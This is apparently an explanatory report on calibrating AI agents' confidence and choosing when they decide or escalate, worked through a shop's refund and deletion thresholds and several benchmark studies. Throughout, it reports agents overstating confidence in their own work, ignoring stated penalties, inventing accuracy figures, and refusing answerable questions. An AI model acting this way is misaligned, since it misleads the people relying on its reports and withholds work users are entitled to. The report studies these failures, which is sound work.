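In the second task, the model could answer factual questions from memory or search first, which reduced the reward. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of a correct answer after a search, multiplied by the share of the reward that remains, is at least the chance of answering correctly from memory. With a 58 percent chance after searching and half the reward left, the model should answer from memory whenever its confidence is above 29 percent. The researchers corrected the model's stated confidence against past results and gave the corrected figure back to the model, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. It was 0.213 when the model always searched and 0.226 when it never did.

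The third task was to read a data file of unknown format. The model could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code straight away. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, it always tested first, even when running the code was cheaper. A version that also received estimated probabilities for each format adapted its choice to the prices of the two actions, and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the version without them.

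The gains outside the game were small. The scoring also differs from the shop's problem because a wrong answer earned no reward but also carried no penalty, and the model could not abstain. Ding and colleagues show that explicit probabilities help a model decide how much to check, but they did not test decisions in which an error does far more harm than a success does good.

### Chains of steps

An agent may take 20 steps to decide a return, such as opening the order, reading the policy, and comparing dates. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. The finished decision therefore falls short of the refund threshold of 0.90, even though every step clears it. Each step would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time to reach 90 percent overall, and about 99.99 percent of the time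 to reach the deletion threshold. The agent should therefore compare the threshold with its confidence in the whole chain, just before it commits.

The same arithmetic applies to a single spoken command. Latif and colleagues point out that a voice agent must correctly judge whether the speaker was addressing it, whether that person may give the order, and what they said. If the agent is 95 percent sure of each and the three are independent, its confidence in the action is about 86 percent. Even if they are not independent, its confidence in the action cannot exceed the lowest of the three.

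If an agent takes twenty steps and each is right 99 percent of the time, between 80 and 99 percent of runs will have no errors, depending on how the errors are correlated. The figure is 80 percent if no run contains more than one error, and 99 percent if all the errors fall in the same runs. When errors cluster, fewer runs fail, but the failed runs contain more errors on average.

One early mistake can also cause later ones. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes coding agents that recognised a familiar error message and applied a stored fix for a different fault. Two database problems produced almost identical messages but needed different repairs, and the wrong fix misdirected the agent's later work. This evidence comes from Iscan's own use of such agents, not from a controlled comparison. If each step is 99 percent reliable only when every earlier step was right, the chance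 of a flawless run is still 82 percent, but a flawed run may do much more damage. C should then reflect the damage from the whole run going wrong, not just from one bad step.

Catching errors during a run makes wrong results much less common. If a check after every step found and repaired nine errors in ten, each step would leave an error only 0.1 percent of the time, and 98 percent of runs would be right. In 100 runs, a single check before payment that stopped nine bad runs in ten would let through about 2 wrong decisions and send about 16 runs to staff, at a cost of 82 dollars. That may be cheaper than 20 checks per run. Either way, the remaining error rate is too high for deletions. A check also has to be independent of the step it examines, because an agent that rereads the same outdated help page will repeat its mistake.

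Multiplying an agent's own confidence across steps can produce a score that mostly reflects the length of the run, because the product falls with every added step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this score on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The score separated successful runs from failed ones well, but so did scores that contained no confidence figures.

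### When the rule fails

The formula depends on an accurate p. If an agent overstates its confidence by one percentage point, it will delete an account when its actual chance of being right is only 98.75 percent, with an expected loss of 25 dollars instead of 5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors. In its tests on remote-sensing images, using a separate threshold for each class worked better.

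The costs may be uncertain too. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, notes that costs can differ from one case to the next just as probabilities do, so a system has to estimate both. The average in the shop's table is too low if the agent errs more often on expensive cases. One account in ten belongs to a business, but if half of all wrong deletions affect business accounts, the average wrong deletion costs 4,400 dollars and the threshold should be 0.9989. A rough range is often enough to decide. If C is between 1,000 and 4,000 dollars, the threshold is between 0.995 and 0.99875, so an agent with 95 percent confidence should escalate wherever C falls in that range.

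Catastrophic losses are harder to handle because the formula uses only averages. In the earlier example, a wrong deletion that spreads to the whole database raises C to 3,000 dollars but the threshold only to 0.9983. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb such a loss. A small shop would go bankrupt, so it needs a separate limit that applies however confident the agent is. Derner tried such a limit in a version of CATWAY that never executed an instruction whose estimated probability of being unsafe was above a set level. The average cost on the household data used for fitting rose only from 0.251 to 0.252.

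The formula also assumes that the person who takes over gets the case right. If staff make the same costly error in a share e of the cases they receive, the average cost of escalating a case is H + eC, and the threshold drops to 1 − H/C − e. If staff wrongly delete 2 of every 100 accounts escalated to them, the deletion threshold falls from 0.9975 to 0.9775. The shop should measure e on escalated cases, which are probably harder than the rest. A failed clarifying question does less harm. In Latif and colleagues' version of the rule for unreliable questions, the agent does nothing if the question fails, so the threshold for costly actions stays close to 1.

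Staff may also have more cases than they can handle. Suppose they can take 40 a day and the thresholds would send them 100. If all cases take equally long, the shop loses least by sending the 40 with the highest expected loss. If the fortieth has an expected loss of 12 dollars, then 12 dollars replaces 5 as the cost of escalating. For that day, the refund threshold falls to 0.76 and the deletion threshold to 0.994.

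## Checking whether the agent's confidence is accurate

The threshold formula uses the agent's reported confidence without checking whether it is accurate. Suppose the agent reports 92 percent confidence in a refund decision, but decisions at that level are right only 84 percent of the time. Since 92 percent is above the refund threshold of 90, the agent decides the case itself. At the reported confidence, the expected loss is 4 dollars, which is less than the 5 dollar cost of a handover. The real expected loss is 16 percent of 50 dollars, or 8 dollars, so each such case costs the shop on average 3 dollars more than escalating it would have. At 100 such cases a day, the extra cost is more than 100,000 dollars a year.

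The opposite mistake, reporting too little confidence, costs less here. An agent that reports 84 percent confidence when its actual chance of being right is 92 percent escalates the case for $5, although deciding it would have had an expected loss of $4. If the agent reports 99 percent and the actual figure is 95, the mistake costs nothing, because the agent should decide the refund either way. The shop mainly needs to know whether the cases the agent places above the threshold belong there.

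### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to gauge an agent's confidence is to ask the model to state a probability along with its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. However, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stated probabilities tend to be high, round numbers and can shift with what the user seems to want to hear.

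A deployer that doesn't ask an agent for a numerical confidence estimate can judge its confidence only from the wording of its answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording reveals. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail removed, such as Geronimo's name from a question about his tribe. When the detail was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed.

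Across both versions, 75.3 percent of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain or mildly qualified statements, and 2.1 percent of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 percent) than when they were right (11.1 percent), but a shop that sent only hedged answers to staff would still miss about three in four wrong answers. This is evidence against relying on tone, but not against asking for a probability, which the study didn't test. It also included no proprietary models.

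A second source is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but some providers withhold them, and the service that Sadi and colleagues used returned none. They also reflect the wording more than the claim. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the token probabilities of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, averaged 97 percent over 554 decisions, but only 53 percent of those decisions were right. The model's stated confidence averaged 55 percent, much closer to its actual accuracy, but was no better at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

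The deployer can also run the same request ten times and count how many answers agree, which costs about ten times as much. Software has to group the answers by meaning, which is harder for actions than for text. As Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result, while identical commands can have different results if something has changed in between. The agent must also draft the action each time without carrying it out, or the shop could pay the same refund ten times. Comparing answers won't reveal an error that they all share, such as one copied from an outdated help page.

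A separate checker, usually another model, can read the request and the draft answer and estimate whether the answer is right. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five cheap "decision models", which return only a verdict and its probability. One test asked whether an answer contradicted its source document or went beyond it. Checking 2,675 answers cost about 11 dollars with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents with a decision model called pplx. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on faulty and sound answers, was almost identical at about 83 percent. But GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9 percent of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent of the sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5 percent and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent. For refunds, a false alarm costs the shop 5 dollars and a miss costs 50, so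 GPT-6 Sol could easily be worth the extra fraction of a cent per check.

A checker from another company is not fully independent either. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave flagship models from six companies the same 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. When at least one model got a question wrong, four or more models got it wrong 47 percent of the time under the original grading and 14 percent under a revised one. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but the models' errors were correlated under both gradings.

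### Three measures, worked on ten cases

To check any of these figures, the deployer compares them with results. Suppose the agent decides ten refund requests and staff later establish which decisions were right:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The agent was 5 points underconfident in the first group and 10 points overconfident in the second. These errors nearly cancel out across all ten cases, where its average confidence was 81 percent and 80 percent of its decisions were right. The **expected calibration error** averages the sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends on the grouping. With all ten cases in one group, it would be 0.01.

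The **Brier score** can be calculated without grouping the decisions. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The six right decisions at 0.95 contribute 0.0025 each, the two right ones at 0.60 contribute 0.16 each, and the two wrong ones at 0.60 contribute 0.36 each. The total is 1.055, and dividing by the ten decisions gives a score of about 0.106. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always reported 50 percent confidence would score 0.25.

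**Discrimination** is whether wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Eight right and two wrong decisions make 16 pairs. The right decision has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in the other 4, so the AUROC is (12 + 2)/16, or 0.875. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the expected AUROC would be 0.5.

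Suppose a second agent makes the same ten decisions but reports 80 percent confidence every time. With a threshold of 90 percent, the first agent decides six cases, all correctly, and escalates four, while the second escalates all ten.

| | First agent | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Cost to the shop | $20 | $50 |

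The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from its confidence which requests it can safely decide. A shop that compared only calibration errors would choose this agent and pay 30 dollars more.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence, even though several of those five were reasonably accurate.

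### How well agents judge their own work

An agent that works through many steps has to estimate whether the whole task will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues, who found the gap described earlier between 77 percent predicted success and 22 percent actual success, collected such estimates before, during and after each of 100 coding tasks. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, one copy wrote the code and another estimated the chance that it was correct. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the run so far at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the finished change but could not run the tests.

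All three models were overconfident about finished work. The 77 percent figure came from Gemini, while GPT predicted a 73 percent success rate and achieved 35 percent, and Claude predicted 61 percent and achieved 27 percent. Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell good work from bad. All three were slightly worse at this after the task than before it, although the differences could be due to chance. During the task, Claude's confidence fell in 97 percent of runs, so a team that escalated whenever it fell would escalate nearly every run. The drops were also similar in size in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

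Kaddour and colleagues then told the estimating copy to look for bugs before giving its figure. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of a check from 23 to 52 cents. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on faulty code than on working code, which suggests the search found real problems, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure. With GPT, confidence fell by 12 points on faulty code and 11 on working code, so the instruction lowered the estimates without making them much better at distinguishing the two.

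A simple correction formula cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the AUROC of those estimates was only 0.58, and the formula cannot raise it because it preserves their order. The corrected estimates match GPT's average success rate but are of very little help in telling which tasks succeeded, much like those of the agent that always reports 80 percent.

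Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in longer runs of up to 50 steps, where the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Combining the estimates from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The shop should therefore check the confidence figures its agent gives just before a refund or deletion separately from earlier ones.

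### Results on newer models

More recent models can be well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had models judge whether a portrait was real. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models identify who wrote unsigned texts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, and then attempt them. The table also includes results from Sánchez's document questions, limited to answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 percent. A positive number means average confidence exceeded accuracy.

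| Model | Task | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Portraits | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | 16 to 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved conjectures | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Portraits | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 0 to 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming authors | −10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming authors | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming authors | 38 |

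The document figures may be somewhat too high, because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers. The conjectures are an extreme case. The model predicted an average success rate of 62 percent on them but solved only 9 of 87. Its estimates were still informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not whether a problem is worth a month's work.

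Averages also hide the ranges where confidence is least accurate. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was 8 to 16 points overconfident on average across sets of medical questions. But the answers it gave an 80 to 90 percent probability were right only 41 percent of the time.

Models tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at command-line tasks before starting. On the harder of two task sets, they lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. A shop that tests its agent on routine refunds will probably underestimate how overconfident the agent is on disputed ones.

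### Correcting the figures on the shop's own cases

None of these tests involved refunds, so the shop has to measure its own agent. Suppose the shop reviews 200 decisions with a reported confidence of about 92 percent and finds that 168 were right. It can then recalibrate by treating a reported 92 percent as 84 percent, and escalate those cases. The true rate could be about 5 points higher or lower, but even 89 percent is below the refund threshold.

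With fewer cases, the shop can fit a formula across the whole range. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a single number. Dividing by about 1.47 turns 92 percent into 84. It also turns 99.75 percent into 98.3, so a deletion that seemed to just reach the threshold would have an expected loss of 34 dollars. The 98.3 figure is an extrapolation, because refund decisions at around 92 percent provide little evidence about deletions at 99.75. The shop should therefore recalibrate each kind of decision separately.

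Recalibration corrects the level of confidence but adds no information about individual cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, temperature scaling cut the overconfidence of the token probabilities from 44 points to almost zero, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct outputs from errors, went from 0.64 to 0.62. An agent that separates them poorly will often escalate nearly everything once its confidence is corrected. That is still better than acting on false confidence, but it saves the shop little work.

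The review must also cover a fair sample of decisions, not only those that drew complaints. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes sorting outputs by confidence and having people check a sample from each group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 refund decisions had high confidence and 100 had low confidence, and staff check 50 of each. If 49 of the high-confidence decisions and 30 of the low-confidence ones are right, the estimated overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 94%. This estimate is valid even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, because it uses confidence only to sort the cases.

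### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction gives a list of options instead of a probability, and guarantees how often the list contains the correct one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. Suppose the shop has 99 past requests for which it knows the correct decision (pay, refuse or ask for proof) and wants the list to be right 90 percent of the time. It takes these steps:

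1. For each past request, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct decision.
2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For each new request, it lists every option to which the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30 percent.

If the agent is 85 percent confident in paying, 10 percent in refusing and 5 percent in asking for proof, the list contains only "pay", and the agent pays. If it is 55 percent confident in paying and 40 percent in refusing, the list contains both, and the case goes to staff.

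The guarantee holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it only limits the error rate across all requests combined. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 50 produce a list of one option and 50 produce a list of two. If the longer lists always contain the right decision and 10 of the single options are wrong, the guarantee is met at 90 percent. But the agent is wrong in 20 percent of the cases it decides itself, an expected loss of 10 dollars per case. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws this distinction and aims to limit the error rate among the answers a system gives, which is what the shop needs.

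The guarantee also requires that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new request could just as well have been one of the old ones. A new returns policy, a wave of fraud or an updated model can break this condition, and so can a change in what the agent reads. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model while it answered alone, then showed it other agents' answers. When those answers were unanimously wrong, the share of lists containing the correct option fell from 90 to 74 percent, although the questions were the same. Lin and colleagues add that an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the standard methods don't directly cover a whole run.

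### How many cases a high threshold needs

Deletions need an error rate of at most 0.25 percent, and it takes many cases to show that an agent achieves it. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing n correct cases in a row is (1 − e)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.25 percent, the shop needs enough cases that a run without errors would have had at most a 5 percent chance if the rate were that high:

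0.9975^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9975 ≈ 1,197

The shop therefore needs about 1,200 deletions without an error. If one error turns up, it needs about 1,900. For refunds, where the agent may be wrong one time in ten, 29 cases without an error are enough. Dividing 3 by the allowed error rate gives the approximate number of error-free cases needed.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Sánchez checked 25 answers that his automatic grader had passed and found all 25 correct, but he notes that an error rate of up to roughly 13 percent would still be consistent with that result.

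Only deletions for which the agent reports at least 99.75 percent confidence count towards the 1,200, since it would escalate the others. If one request in five reaches that level, the shop needs 6,000 requests, which takes 300 days at 20 a day. An agent that is good enough may also fail the test, since one with a true error rate of 0.1 percent has only a 30 percent chance of getting through 1,197 cases without an error. If the shop switches to a new model partway through, the earlier cases no longer show how the current agent performs.

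The shop can collect these cases with little extra work by letting staff keep handling deletions while the agent records what it would have done. But if staff wrongly approve 2 deletions in 100, as in the earlier example, their decisions are too unreliable to measure an error rate of 1 in 400. Someone would have to review each case where the agent and the staff member disagreed, and would still miss cases where both made the same mistake.

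Error rates are hardest to check where errors cost the most, because the acceptable rate is lower and such cases are often rarer. About 120 of the 1,200 deletions would involve business accounts. If none of those 120 were errors, the shop could conclude only that the error rate for business accounts is probably below 2.5 percent. At 7,400 dollars per error, that still allows an expected loss of up to 185 dollars per deletion, 37 times the 5-dollar cost of a handover. To lower that limit to 5 dollars, the shop would need more than 4,000 business deletions without an error, and a small shop may never have that many.

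Staff can find faults faster by writing difficult requests themselves, such as a deletion request from a customer's former partner who still knows the password. If the agent approves 3 of 50 such requests, the shop has found a serious weakness without waiting for a real case. But it still doesn't know the overall error rate, because that also depends on how often the agent receives such requests in real use.

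## Testing whether the agent acts on the costs it is given

An agent can report accurate confidence and still ignore it when it decides. The shop may tell its agent that a wrong refund decision costs 50 dollars and a handover costs 5, and the agent may still decide cases itself when it is 70 percent confident. To test whether the agent uses the stated costs, the shop has to change them and check whether the decisions change too.

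### The penalty test

The test varies only the stated cost of a wrong decision and keeps the cases the same. Suppose the shop gives the agent 100 old refund requests, repeating each one several times in new conversations with a different cost each time. The shop records whether the agent decided or escalated, whether its decision was right, and how confident it was. The shop should ask for the confidence in a separate conversation that doesn't mention costs, so that they can't influence the answer.

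Suppose the agent is 97 percent confident in 40 of the requests, 92 percent in 30, 85 percent in 20 and 60 percent in 10. The stated cost doesn't affect how likely the agent is to be right, so changing it should move only the threshold and leave these figures the same. Each time the threshold passes one of the four confidence levels, the agent should start escalating that group too. The last two columns of the table describe an agent that ignores the stated cost and decides every request itself.

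| Stated cost of an error (dollars) | Threshold | Requests to escalate | Consistency if the agent never escalates | Average regret if it never escalates (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 10 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 30 | 70% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 60 | 40% | 6.40 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 100 | 0% | 48.00 |

**Policy consistency** is the share of decisions that match what the agent's own confidence and the stated cost of an error imply. **Regret** is the extra expected loss from choosing the worse option, also based on the agent's own confidence. For example, if the stated cost of an error is 100 dollars and the agent decides a request at 92 percent confidence, the expected loss is 8 dollars. Escalating the request would have cost 5 dollars, so the regret is 3 dollars.

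The number of escalations should therefore rise with the cost, and it will stay flat if the agent ignores the cost. It can also stay flat when the agent is working correctly. An agent that is 99.9 percent confident in its decision on every request, and right to be, should decide all 100 of them itself at every cost in the table. The test only works on cases hard enough for the threshold to affect whether the agent escalates.

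Both measures also assume that the agent's stated confidence is accurate. An agent that claimed 99.9 percent confidence in everything would have perfect consistency and no regret at these costs, however often it was wrong. The shop should therefore also add up what the decisions would actually have cost.

### Penalties that change almost nothing

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) ran this kind of test, called RiskEval, on ten models. As usual, a correct answer scored 1 point and abstaining scored 0. The prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold for answering ranged from 9 to 99 percent confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

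The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, which is correct, but it means they had the information they needed to abstain and didn't use it. On the two harder sets, policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 and dropped sharply from 10 onwards. The shop's table shows the same pattern for an agent that never changes its behaviour. Its consistency falls only because the right decision changes as the penalty rises. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

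The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The figures below are for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. On this scale, abstaining on every question scores 0 and answering every question wrongly scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decided | Score when the rule decided |
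|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano gained the most because the rule made it abstain from most questions, as its average confidence was 51 percent and it rarely reached a threshold of 91 percent or more. Even with the rule, all ten models scored below 0, which is what a program would score by abstaining from every question. The models were too often highly confident in wrong answers, and a threshold can't catch those. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten because its high confidence made answering look like nearly the right choice, but it still did badly.

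A shop that enforces the threshold in software therefore has to correct the agent's confidence first. Humanity's Last Exam is an unusually severe test of that confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. On routine refunds, the same threshold could therefore escalate too many cases instead of too few.

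### Supplying the accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju made the agent's task easier by including a note with each case on how accurately a simple statistical rule had predicted similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The agent made its prediction and then, in a second message, chose whether to go ahead or escalate.

In the baseline, which stated no costs, all eight models escalated less as the supplied accuracy rose. But the accuracy at which they switched from mostly escalating to mostly going ahead ranged from about 53 percent to above 100 percent, and neither size nor family predicted it. GPT-5-nano switched at 91 percent and GPT-5-mini at about 53, while the smaller of two Qwen models switched at 56 percent and the larger at 81. A company that replaced a model with a cheaper one from the same family could unknowingly change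 how often its agent escalates.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, so a model should go ahead only if its chance of being right is above 75 percent. They tested both models with and without extra reasoning before the answer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between going ahead and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
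|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both, because reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it went ahead too often. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their percentages are less certain. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although it had both numbers it needed.

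Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, removed nearly all of these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers with three steps: take the accuracy from the note, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in all but one borderline case. The tests included film recommendations, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the note, the share of correct choices dropped to about 84 percent because the model made up accuracy figures for the formula.

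The training therefore taught the model to do a calculation on numbers it was given. One line of code can do the same calculation, so the result is a weak reason to train a model when both numbers are available. Training is more useful when the costs and accuracy figures appear in ordinary prose, which code can't easily read. The training also stopped at a cost ratio of 50. The shop's ratio is 10 for refunds but 400 for deletions, which is outside the range of both this study and RiskEval.

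### Low stakes and high stakes

An agent that misjudges the penalty for errors may answer too readily in one setting and decline too readily in another. Wu and colleagues found both problems in the same models. Their high-stakes rule gave 1 point for a correct answer and took away 8 for a wrong one, while their low-stakes rule gave 8 and took away 1. Every question had four options, so a blind guess under the low-stakes rule earned 1.25 points on average (a quarter of 8, minus three quarters of 1). Declining earned nothing, so it was never sensible under that rule.

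Three models answered graduate-level science questions under several such rules. At low stakes, they declined 1 to 6 percent of the questions, which gave away points. They declined more often as the penalty grew, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But even when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, they declined only 5 to 22 percent, and they were wrong far too often to justify answering the rest.

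To find the reason, the researchers read 100 of the models' explanations. Only 4 included an expected value calculation, and all 4 calculations were correct. In the simple gamble described earlier, 95 out of 100 explanations included one.

Separating the steps helped. In the version that worked best, the model answered the question in one call, gave its confidence in a second, and decided whether to submit the answer in a third. The table shows the average points per question for six models at 1 against 8.

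| Prompt | General knowledge | Medical exam questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the scoring | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
| Scoring rule stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one call | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps in one prompt barely helped, while separate calls recovered much of the loss. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate calls. But the average model in this test still scored below 0 on two of the three sets, which is worse than if it had declined every question. The extra calls take time and money, and they are pointless when the stakes are low, because the best prompt in that case didn't offer the option of declining.

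### Costs the agent has to judge for itself

In all of these experiments, the model was told what an error would cost. In UtilityBench (October 2026), a benchmark by Lei and colleagues, each question has its own error cost, but the model is given only the question. Half of the questions can be answered, and the other half can't, because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

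A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that has no proper answer. Refusing an answerable question loses 2 points, since the user has to seek help elsewhere. A wrong answer loses the number of points assigned to that question as its error cost. For an answerable question with an error cost of 20, the model should answer if its confidence is at least (20 − 2)/(1 + 20), or about 86 percent. With an error cost of 2, it should always answer.

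The overall score also depends on which answers a system would keep if it could give only some of them. Lei and colleagues rank the responses, keep the top share, replace the rest with abstentions and average the points. They repeat this for every share from none to all, then rescale the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. In the main comparison of 20 models, they simply ranked answers ahead of refusals.

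| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 14 more questions in every hundred correctly than GPT-5 but scored 0.005 lower, which is close to a tie, so the extra accuracy brought no overall benefit. It also tried to answer more of the questions that had no proper answer. Replacing an unnecessary refusal with a correct answer gains 3 points in any subject, but answering when the model should have refused turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of the full error cost, which can be much larger. Gemini 3.6 Flash was about as accurate as GPT-5 and scored far higher because it refused more of the unanswerable questions.

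The 20 models ran without extended reasoning. When it was switched on for four of them, all four answered 7 to 18 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly but refused 9 to 24 points fewer of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score rose by about 0.03, two models' scores barely changed, and the score of Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 fell by 0.06. In the escalation study, reasoning without a stated cost also made Qwen3.5-9B more accurate but less likely to hold back.

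The effects of prompts also varied by model. A general hint that the model could refuse raised the scores of four models by 0.07 to 0.13. Asking the model to consider how risky an error would be before answering worked better than the hint for DeepSeek V4 Flash but worse for the other three, and it barely helped Qwen3.7 Plus. These models apparently can't reliably judge how harmful an error on a given question would be, which is a reason for the shop to supply its own cost table.

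The benchmark's costs are open to a similar doubt, because language models judged them. Lei and colleagues compared the resulting order with the judgments of 25 people on 1,500 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be complete agreement. That supports the order of the costs more than their size, which affects the score. The score also depends on the penalty chosen for an unnecessary refusal. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed noticeably from 8 upwards. Half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, so a deployer whose users seldom ask such questions should give the refusal column less weight than the benchmark does.

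### Evidence that models act on their beliefs

Other research is more favourable. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* sums up earlier evaluations by calling frontier models "imperfect but fairly coherent" decision-makers. The main support comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models 200 cases from each of four medical problems, such as structural heart disease, using prompts that stated no costs. In one conversation the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

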